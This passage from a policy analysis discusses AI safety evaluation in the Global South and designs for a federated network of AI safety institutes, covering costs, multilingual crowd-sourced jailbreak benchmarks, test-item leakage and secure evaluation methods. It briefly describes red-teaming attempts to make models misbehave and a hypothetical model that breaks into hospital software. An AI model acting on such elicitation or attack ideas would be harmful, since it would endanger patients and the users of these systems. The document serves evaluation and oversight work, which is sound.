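Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research organisation Digital Futures Lab, said many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institute soon. She and four partner organisations launched a network at the February summit to do some of the work of such institutes. Its members call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, though it appeared in the session's title as the Global South AI Safety Research Network.

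The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) lists fifteen members of the network. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, CeRAI, ITS Rio, International Innovation Corps and the Global Center itself. The others are Derechos Digitales, Karya, GxD Hub, the Khazanah Research Institute, Masakhane, the Collective Intelligence Project, the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative, AI Commons, roost and Cognizant AI Lab. Cognizant helps companies and governments deploy AI, so it may have a commercial interest in what the network recommends.

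Singh promised the IndiaAI Mission's support without naming a sum. Some of the founders' money comes from the Global North. Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's foreign ministry fund the Global Center's flagship projects and a separate African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security that it runs with the University of Cape Town. These public funders are less awkward than an AI developer would be, but their priorities may change when their governments change.

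Aneja announced five projects for the network's first year.

| Project | Partners named at the launch | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual benchmarks | Collective Intelligence Project, Karya | Test models in more languages |
| Gender and safety | GxD Hub, Global Center on AI Governance | Classify gender-related harms and improve the reporting of incidents |
| Procurement | – | Help governments use test results when they buy AI |
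| Evaluation methods | ITS Rio | Develop methods that suit local concerns and capacity, starting with effects on jobs |
| Health information systems | – | Find out whether language models help clinicians |

The procurement project could matter more than its title suggests, because a ministry can refuse to buy a product until the seller supplies logs, a test account and results in local languages, even if it can't force a developer to hand over an unreleased model.

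At the launch, Thigo called the network "timely but also late" and suggested regional branches, an annual red-teaming exercise and a safety report for the Global South. The network took up the last idea within three months. Digital Futures Lab's May newsletter, *Issue #32* (2026), announced a Global South AI Safety Report, with a first edition planned before the 2027 AI summit in Switzerland. In a submission to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the network also called for evaluation capacity that doesn't depend on companies' own reports. The newsletter mentions no finished benchmark or evaluation, but three months is too short to expect one.

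By then the Global Center had begun its work on gender, and its African Hub was meeting community organisations to build registers of the harms that women and girls suffer through AI. Ravindran was worried because several AI safety networks were starting at once, including ones in Africa and China and others through the UN, and he wanted them to coordinate. If they don't, the field's few specialists could spend much of their time on one another's committees.

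### The study of the assurance gap

Dias wrote her study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose advisers include people from technology companies and civil society. She drew on desk research, consultations in the partnership's working group, and interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America, and East and Southeast Asia. The interviewees came from civil society, universities and firms that check AI systems. They know the practical problems well, but they also stand to gain from more funding for this work, and a finance minister might have ranked the problems differently.

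One barrier to testing is the diversity of languages and risks. India alone has more than 120 languages, and the risks that worry people range from scams in Southeast Asia to environmental damage in the Pacific islands. A translated test may also leave out what matters most. BBQ, a widely used American test for bias, covers race, religion and several other characteristics but not caste. Before Indian researchers could test a model with an adapted version, they had to check the question templates, have people verify that they made sense in India, translate them into seven languages, have translators check the results, and design new measures.

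Money, equipment and skills are also scarce. Dias cites HELM, a Stanford project that put 30 models through 42 kinds of test. Using the closed models through their commercial interfaces cost $38,001, and testing the open ones took about 19,500 hours on graphics processors (GPUs), or more than three months of continuous use of an eight-GPU machine. Cloud GPUs rent for between $500 and $64,000 a month. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI.

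These costs are high for a university department but manageable for a government. India could have paid HELM's bill for closed models with about 2 per cent of its $2 million. Testing agents can be much more expensive. HELM used about 12.2 billion tokens in total, while AISI allows up to 100 million for one attempt at a cyber range, so about 120 attempts could use as many tokens as all of HELM. A small institute can therefore afford to test many models with questions long before it can afford to measure how well one of them hacks.

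Some legal obstacles come from laws that exist for good reasons. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use costly methods, including training on data that never leaves people's devices, to comply with data protection rules during safety testing. Dias thinks anonymised data would have protected privacy about as well for much less money. Her interviewees also described weak demand for checks. The companies that pay for them mostly have foreign clients and want to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU AI Act. A government that made checks compulsory might face tariff threats, as the EU has, with much less economic power to resist them.

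Dias recommends that a country first assess its own AI risks, then choose methods, build skills and infrastructure, set criteria, and look for partners abroad. This order is sensible because it stops a small country from copying AISI's list of risks when the main harm to its own citizens is losing money to scams. She would prioritize critical uses such as health care, education and finance.

Where technical tests are too hard, she also suggests starting with checks on how organisations manage AI, for instance against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This advice is less convincing. One of her interviewees said that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff for this work, and that few people there understand the standard yet. A company can also follow good procedures and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in Hausa.

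### Testing without early access

A country without early access can still test any model sold to the public. The tester chooses a language and a risk, and records the model's version and the date because the developer may change the model soon afterwards. The tester then collects questions, and native speakers should write at least some of them. Tattle, an Indian civil-society group, brought together Hindi-speaking social workers, journalists, researchers and people affected by abuse to write and adapt just over 1,000 prompts on hate speech and sex crimes.

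The tester then sends the prompts to the model and has native speakers grade the answers. Running the same prompts in English shows whether a failure is specific to the language or more general.

The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark, published on 29 July 2026, came from a competition that the mobile industry group GSMA ran with Zindi, a data-science platform. According to Tech.Africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026), 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make a model misbehave, and 4,216 passed validation. Requests for harmful instructions were the largest group, at 14.5 per cent, and requests for unsafe medical advice made up 7.7 per cent.

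The margins of error below show how precisely a tester could measure a model's failure rate in each language, assuming the rate is near one half and the prompts are a random sample of possible attacks.

| Language | Share of tests | Approximate number | 95% margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,408 | ±3 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 911 | ±3 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 594 | ±4 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 392 | ±5 |
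| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 | ±6 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 156 | ±8 |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 139 | ±8 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 135 | ±8 |

The published shares add up to only 95 per cent. Participants chose prompts they hoped would work as attacks, so a failure rate on this benchmark would not measure how often ordinary users get harmful answers. It would still be useful for comparing two models, or one model before and after an update.

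Tech.Africa claims that safeguards which work in English "routinely collapse" in languages with little training data, but the organisers have published no scores for any model, so the claim can't yet be checked against the benchmark. The Network's exercise found a smaller gap on average, with every language within about 10 to 15 per cent of English, although safeguards against jailbreaks were weaker.

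Anyone can now fill in the missing scores. Sending 4,216 prompts to a model costs little, and most of the expense is grading the answers. If a native speaker needs two minutes for each answer, grading one model takes about 140 hours, or three and a half weeks of full-time work.

Testing local applications is probably the best use of a small team, because foreign institutes are unlikely to do it. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi at the February launch. A pregnant woman who writes in her own language that her waters have broken needs to get to a health facility. The literal English translation is that she has thrown away water, so an advice service that relies on it may miss the emergency.

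To test such a service, midwives could write 100 messages describing real emergencies in the words their patients use. If the service missed four, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true miss rate would be about 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. With 2,000 such messages a year, it would miss around 80 emergencies, but could miss anywhere from about 30 to 200. A ministry of health would have good reason to keep a nurse checking the messages until the developer had fixed the problem. The test would also cover the whole service, including the translation step, which a test of the underlying model alone would leave out.

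With open-weight models, a country can run further tests, such as checking whether a local company's fine-tuning has damaged the safeguards. Dias estimates that evaluating a medium-sized or large model takes at least four to eight GPUs with 40 to 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Some harms appear only after people have used a product for a while. Thigo said that Kenyans often turn to one popular model for emotional support or companionship, and Sibande asked how anyone would notice that a user had become too dependent on a chatbot. Testers can study such harms with interviews, surveys and a public register of incidents. A register shows what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are, since most victims never report them and nobody knows how many people used the product without trouble.

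All of this testing happens after release, so it gives no early warning. A country that relies on it may also have little power to act on the results. Kenya, for example, has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe. Such a country may only be able to publish the results and refuse to buy a bad product.

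### Local tests, deployment or shared facilities

A poor country could reasonably decide that it has better uses for its money than AI testing. Dias accepts that fighting hunger and ethnic violence comes first in some of the least developed countries. Others would rather spend on getting useful AI to people. The Alliance for Inclusive AI, a coalition of three development organisations, wants to raise $100 million and reach 100 million people by 2030, according to TechTrendsKE's *Alliance for inclusive AI launches with $100M goal*. That would be a dollar per person, and any spending on testing would leave less for clinics or farms.

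There is also a case for pooling the money, because dozens of small institutes would otherwise each buy GPUs that stand idle between evaluations. CIPESA, an African technology policy organisation, supports a "CERN for AI", a global public computing facility open to researchers from developing countries. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asks for a global fund for computing in the Global South. The UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI with a similar purpose, and Dias wants testing to be a core part of it.

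There is still little evidence that local testing finds risks others miss. The Malawian example shows how a failure could happen, but Sibande gave no count of missed emergencies. Chair described a farming tool whose male voice could put women at risk where domestic violence is common, and said something similar had happened with an internet project. These accounts are good reasons to test locally, but they don't show how many serious problems a local team would find on a given budget.

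Testing looks like a better investment when it is funded from a particular product's budget. One per cent of the alliance's $100 million would be $1 million, half of what India initially set aside for trust and safety nationwide. That would pay for many tests like the one with the midwives. If patients trust a service that misses emergencies, it can do more harm than no service.

Countries can share computing much more easily than the rest of the work of testing. A regional centre could run the models and maintain the software for twenty countries, as Singapore ran the models for the other members in the Network's multilingual exercise. Each country would still need people to write the prompts and grade the answers, because a grader in Singapore is unlikely to know what a woman in rural Malawi means when she writes that she has thrown away water.

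## Designs for a federated testing network

In a federated network, national institutes stay independent but use common methods and share or recognise each other's results. The International Network has agreed on some methods, but its members have no duty to share results. Three proposals written in late 2024, before the Network's first meeting, describe how it could do more.

### The proposals of 2024

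*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes three tiers of membership. Core members would be countries with an established institute. They would vote, lead working groups and see everything the Network shares, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Associate members, whose governments have only begun to work on AI safety, would join working groups and receive some of the material but have no vote. Observers, such as companies, universities and other governments, would advise on particular projects. The tiers would let the Network admit more countries without giving all of them its most sensitive material. A country could also join through a regional body, as EU members do, and save the cost of its own institute.

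Adan and colleagues would give Britain and the United States permanent seats on a small secretariat, with one to three other members serving in rotation. This made sense in 2024, when the two countries had the most developed institutes. It has looked riskier since September 2026, when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from AISI. NIST had announced in February that the US centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Other members presumably advocate for their own countries too, but a permanent seat would make it harder for them to work around a government that had changed its mind.

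CSIS recommends starting with a few specific projects and giving members influence in proportion to the time, money and expertise they contribute. New members would first have to show enough expertise to be useful. Tying influence to contributions would reward governments for investing in their institutes, but the result depends on what counts as a contribution. If only money and engineers count, Kenya would have almost no say, although the multilingual tests needed Kenyan graders as much as Singaporean computers. Microsoft funded the CSIS paper, and a company that sells in many countries would benefit from one set of tests instead of ten. The paper uses that benefit as one of its main arguments for the Network.

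*Safer together*, a guest post by The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for mutual recognition, under which all members would give credit to a test that one of them had run. It also suggests that institutes specialise, but warns that a political dispute could cut a member off from a partner it relies on. It compares three homes for a secretariat:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main drawback |
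|---|---|---|
| Rotates among members, as in the G7 | Members share influence | Priorities shift and experience gets lost |
| Stays in one country | Stable, with established staff and contacts | The host may dominate |
| Sits within the UN or OECD | Reaches countries without an institute | Slow, and harder for companies to work with |

Some experts now prefer a group of "middle powers", possibly led by Canada. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that participants at a private meeting in Ottawa doubted whether the United States was acting in good faith on AI safety. Such a group could agree on methods and test open-weight models without the United States, but it would probably struggle to get access to unreleased American models.

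### A central laboratory, a federation or bilateral agreements

A central laboratory would test models for all its members with one staff and one set of computers. This would be the cheapest way to give a poor country expert results, and only one site would need protection. But a mistake in the laboratory's methods would mislead every member, and the host government could block access to it, as the US government blocked two Anthropic models in June 2026. None of the three proposals from 2024 is this centralized.

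With bilateral agreements, each pair of institutes decides what to exchange. Covering every pair of n members would take n(n − 1)/2 agreements, or 45 for the Network's ten members. In practice, institutes sign with partners that have something to offer, so the weakest institutes get the fewest agreements. The advantage of bilateral agreements is trust, especially between countries whose intelligence services already share secrets.

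Members of a federation follow common rules, but models and secret test questions stay with the institute that holds them, because material shared with every member could leak from the one with the weakest security.

Adan and colleagues want the whole Network to share methods and some results, but want access to unreleased models to stay bilateral. They argue that the models are too sensitive to distribute widely, that companies want to choose who receives them, and that the Network has no way to pressure a company. They add that members' regulatory powers differ, which matters more now that the Commission can fine developers.

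### What would pass between institutes

Sharing results can mean anything from publishing a guide to handing over a working cyberattack. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, suggests asking whether each kind of information contains a company's secrets, and whether a leak would help someone build a more powerful model or misuse an existing one. If the answer to both questions is no, the two institutes should share the information with the whole Network. If the answer to either is clearly yes, they should keep it or share it only with trusted allies. Uncertain cases depend on each country's priorities.

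**Methods.** Small institutes gain the most from shared methods and software, which save them years of work. An institute reveals little sensitive information by sharing its testing standards, its definition of an incident or a tool such as Inspect. Detailed elicitation techniques are more sensitive, because a criminal can use the same prompts as a tester to bring out a model's hacking skills. Commercial rivalry is also a barrier, because a technique that improves a model's performance could help a competing developer. The Network, which abbreviates its new name to NAAIMES, already publishes its general advice in a guide for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). Members plan to work next on guidance for testing agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

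**Test items.** An institute can check another's results if it has the test questions. But if the questions reach the internet, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not, and those models will score well from memory. Each extra recipient makes this contamination more likely. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2 per cent chance a year of leaking the questions, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

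The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026) recommends keeping part of every test set private and comparing a model's scores on the two parts. Suppose an institute splits 200 questions at random, publishes 100 and keeps 100 private. A later model answers 80 of the public questions and 60 of the private ones correctly. The standard error of the gap is √(0.8 × 0.2/100 + 0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 6 points, so the 20-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the private score is the better estimate of the model's ability. The paper adds that developers can generate new training questions from the public ones, so an institute has to withhold a large share to reduce the risk much.

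Secrecy law may forbid an institute from sharing any of its questions about weapons. The institute can still describe how it wrote and checked them, and provide a few harmless invented examples.

Transcripts let a second institute check that a result is sound, but they also reveal the most confidential information. A single transcript can contain the secret questions, the model's hidden reasoning and a complete attack. Company confidentiality and secrecy law both apply, so it is often most practical for a colleague from the partner institute to read the transcripts on site.

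A government that wants to buy a model, or warn hospitals about it, needs to know which model a finding concerns. Before release, competitors could learn from a finding what a developer is about to launch and how good it is, so company confidentiality and commercial rivalry are the main barriers to sharing it. After release, a finding reveals little that competitors couldn't discover themselves. Thurnherr therefore reserves a test result for trusted allies until the model is released, and treats it as an uncertain case afterwards.

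**Urgent warnings.** Countries without early access gain most from a warning, because they have no other way to learn of the danger before release. Attackers can also learn from a warning where to look. Secrecy law may delay a warning based on a classified test, and the developer's contract may forbid it.

Thurnherr's rule, applied strictly, would keep a warning about an unreleased model from most of the Network. That is too cautious, because a useful warning can leave out the model's name, the prompts and the transcript. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. The Canadian AI Safety Institute divides information by audience. The developer may need every detail of a vulnerability, trusted government bodies can get sensitive details over a secure channel, and the public should get an account that doesn't help attackers. Adan and colleagues suggest copying the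 Financial Action Task Force, an international body against money laundering, which has helped national financial intelligence units exchange information securely.

### The Common Criteria precedent

Governments already accept one another's security tests for IT products, such as firewalls and encrypted drives, under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A developer states which security requirements its product meets. A qualified laboratory tests the product against them, and a national authority checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other participating countries recognise the certificate, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the evaluation in each one.

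Countries can join a testing network without being able to test anything themselves. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, the Common Criteria arrangement had 36 participants in August 2025, including Ethiopia and Bangladesh, which accept certificates but don't issue them. In March 2023, 18 national schemes issued certificates. An AI testing network could divide its members the same way, giving countries without an institute a formal right to rely on the others' results.

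Countries recognise one another's certificates only up to a fairly low level. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's information security agency BSI, explains that the 2014 version covers evaluations up to level 2 out of 7. It also covers products tested against a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts from several countries write for one type of product. The Common Criteria Management Committee's *Vision Statement* bases the level of recognition on what all members can achieve, so that results are comparable and reproducible. A government that wants more assurance has to arrange it separately. AI institutes could likewise recognise one another's results on routine automated tests long before they trusted each other's judgement on biological weapons.

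The arrangement also has rules for products that change after certification. Under Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021), the developer analyses how a change affects security, and the national authority decides whether the effect is minor or major. After a minor change, the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate. After a major one, a laboratory must re-evaluate the product, reusing earlier work where it can. A third procedure, re-assessment, tests an unchanged product against new methods of attack.

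These rules would work badly for frontier models. An engineer can often show that a firewall patch affects only one function, but further training can change weights throughout a model, and nobody can reliably predict from the new weights which abilities have improved. An authority would therefore have to treat almost every new version as a major change. With monthly updates, that would mean 60 evaluations over the five years that a Common Criteria certificate normally lasts.

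The five-year validity period for Common Criteria certificates is mostly for administrative convenience. *Certificate validity* (2021) states that a certificate is technically valid only at the time it is issued, because nobody can predict new attacks. The problem is worse for AI, since better prompts, more tools or a larger token budget can make an unchanged model more dangerous. If frontier capabilities double every four months, as AISI estimates, they would double 15 times in five years.

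A Common Criteria certificate confirms that a product meets written requirements, but AI institutes have no agreed pass mark, and AISI refuses to call any model safe. Members could still recognise one another's measurements, such as "this version, with these tools and this token budget, finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts". Each government would decide for itself whether the risk was acceptable. The record should name the exact model version and expire when the developer changes the model or testers find a much better elicitation method.

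Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in October 2019, though it still accepts those issued by other countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre thought that testing individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security, and few British developers or customers wanted certificates. If several large AI institutes also stopped issuing certificates, the remaining members would have few to recognise.

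### Testing without handing over data or weights

Some barriers to sharing are technical as well as legal. Developers want to keep their models' weights secret, as institutes do their test questions. In an ordinary test through an interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, but the developer can record the questions. If the institute runs the model itself, the developer can't see the questions but has to trust the institute with the weights.

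One solution is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the machine's owner can't look into. The developer loads encrypted weights, the institute loads encrypted questions, and only the scores come out. Both sides have to trust the hardware and check the program that runs inside. The institute also needs proof that the developer loaded the right model. The developer can provide a digital fingerprint of the weights before the test. The institute can later compare it with the fingerprint of the model on sale, provided someone the institute trusts can inspect that model.

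Another method lets institutes combine numbers without revealing them. Suppose three institutes have counted 12, 7 and 20 serious failures in confidential tests and want to know only the total. Each splits its count into three random-looking numbers, keeps one and sends one to each of the others:

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 12 | 31 | −45 | 26 |
| B's count, 7 | −18 | 9 | 16 |
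| C's count, 20 | 5 | 40 | −25 |
| Sum of the column | 18 | 4 | 17 |

Each institute announces only the sum of its column. The three sums add up to 39, the correct total, and no institute has seen another's count. Real systems draw the shares from a very large fixed range, so that one share reveals nothing about the count. Two institutes that work together can still find the third's count by subtracting their own from the total. Running a whole language model on numbers split this way is possible in principle, but usually far too slow for a frontier model.

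The US centre is now studying such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops open-source software for them. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced the research agreement in March. The partners want to evaluate AI systems while keeping the data, the model or the benchmark confidential. They will use OpenMined's PySyft, which lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, as ExecutiveGov (2026) explains. In such systems, the tester typically sends a program to the data's owner, who runs it and returns only approved results.

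The partners have announced plans but no results. The uses that NIST mentions, such as measuring how much AI raises productivity, are also easier than testing for dangerous capabilities. A closed system works well for a fixed set of questions with automatic scoring. But red-teamers have to read each answer before deciding what to try next, and the Network's exercises showed how often automatic graders make mistakes, so someone would still have to see at least some of the transcripts.

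### One dangerous finding under three designs

Lakeside, the invented company introduced at the start, plans to launch a new version of Heron in 14 days. Northland's institute has early access and finds that Heron, with its safeguards off, can break into a program that hospitals in many countries use for patient records. It succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. Northland immediately tells Lakeside and the program's maker, which needs ten days to write a fix. Southland belongs to the same network and its hospitals use the program, but its institute has no early access.

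| Design | Who else learns before launch | When | What Southland can do before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | Northland's close partners | Within days, if Lakeside's contract allows it | Nothing specific, unless it is one of those partners |
| Federation with a duty to warn | Every member, in outline | A general notice on day 2, details on day 10 | Restrict access to hospital systems, then install the fix |
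| Central laboratory | Every member government | Possibly on day 1 | The same, and its staff at the laboratory can read the evidence |

In the federation, the first notice should not name the program. If it did and someone leaked it, attackers would have eight days before the fix was ready. Northland could instead advise every member to limit outside connections to patient records, and name the program when the fix comes out on day 10. Southland's hospitals would then have four days to install it before the launch. Under bilateral agreements, they might install the fix as a routine update, but they wouldn't know it was urgent.

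Southland could also use the four days to test whether Heron would help with the attack in Southland's language. It could write 100 requests for such help. If Lakeside agreed, Northland could run them on the finished version of Heron and return only the scores. Southland's government could postpone buying Heron until it had the scores, but it could not make Lakeside delay the launch, and it would have to trust Northland's account of the original finding.

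The central laboratory seems fastest if Lakeside gives it the model, but a company would be much more reluctant to do so if every finding went straight to ten or more governments. The laboratory might then have nothing to report, and Southland would be no better off than under bilateral agreements. The federation requires less of Lakeside, because the model stays with an institute the company already trusts.

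The federation helps only if its members have a duty to warn, and the Network's members do not yet have one. They would need to agree in advance on what counts as urgent, who sends the notice and how long a developer may object. They could then put the same terms into their contracts with developers. In 2024, *Safer together* proposed emergency communication protocols, which would cost far less than a laboratory.

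### Whether China should join

China is not a member of the Network. According to Adan and colleagues, it had no official national institute in 2024, though several Chinese organisations did similar work. The government-supported Shanghai AI Lab built OpenCompass, a widely used testing platform, and a benchmark that includes tests of whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. CAICT, a think tank within the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, tests models on its own platform, Fangsheng. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance researches policy and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

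The case for including China is that a dangerous Chinese model could harm people in every member country. Members can already test Chinese models whose weights are public, as the US centre did with DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST. But they usually have to wait for the release, and a Chinese tester might be able to warn them earlier. Common definitions and methods would also make it harder for either side to dismiss the other's results as propaganda.

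The case against admitting China as a full member is mainly about leaks and trust. Elicitation methods can help a rival improve its own models or attack someone else's. Thurnherr points out that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, since a safer model is often also more reliable. Members might therefore share less with one another if China took part. The US centre's job includes tracking competition with China, so the US is unlikely to consent to full membership. China and other members also disagree about how a model should answer political questions, so they could hardly agree on a common test of those answers.

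Adan and colleagues suggest two compromises. China could become an associate member and attend only some meetings, as it did at Bletchley Park, or the Network could admit individual Chinese scientists and institutions as observers. Admitting scientists would be easier politically, but a university researcher may have no authority to pass on a warning about an unreleased model. CAICT is closer to the government, so it could be more useful in an emergency, but admitting it would worry the other members more.

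The objections are strong for test items, transcripts and unreleased models, which even the current members don't all share. They are much weaker for published methods, which anyone in China can already read, and for definitions of an incident. A short project on those definitions would be a sensible start, because members could end it without expelling anyone. Warnings are harder to share, because Chinese hospitals need to know about a danger that threatens hospitals everywhere, but early notice of an unfixed flaw could help a Chinese intelligence service, as it could a Western one. The Network could send China the warning when the fix is ready, and ask for the same in return.
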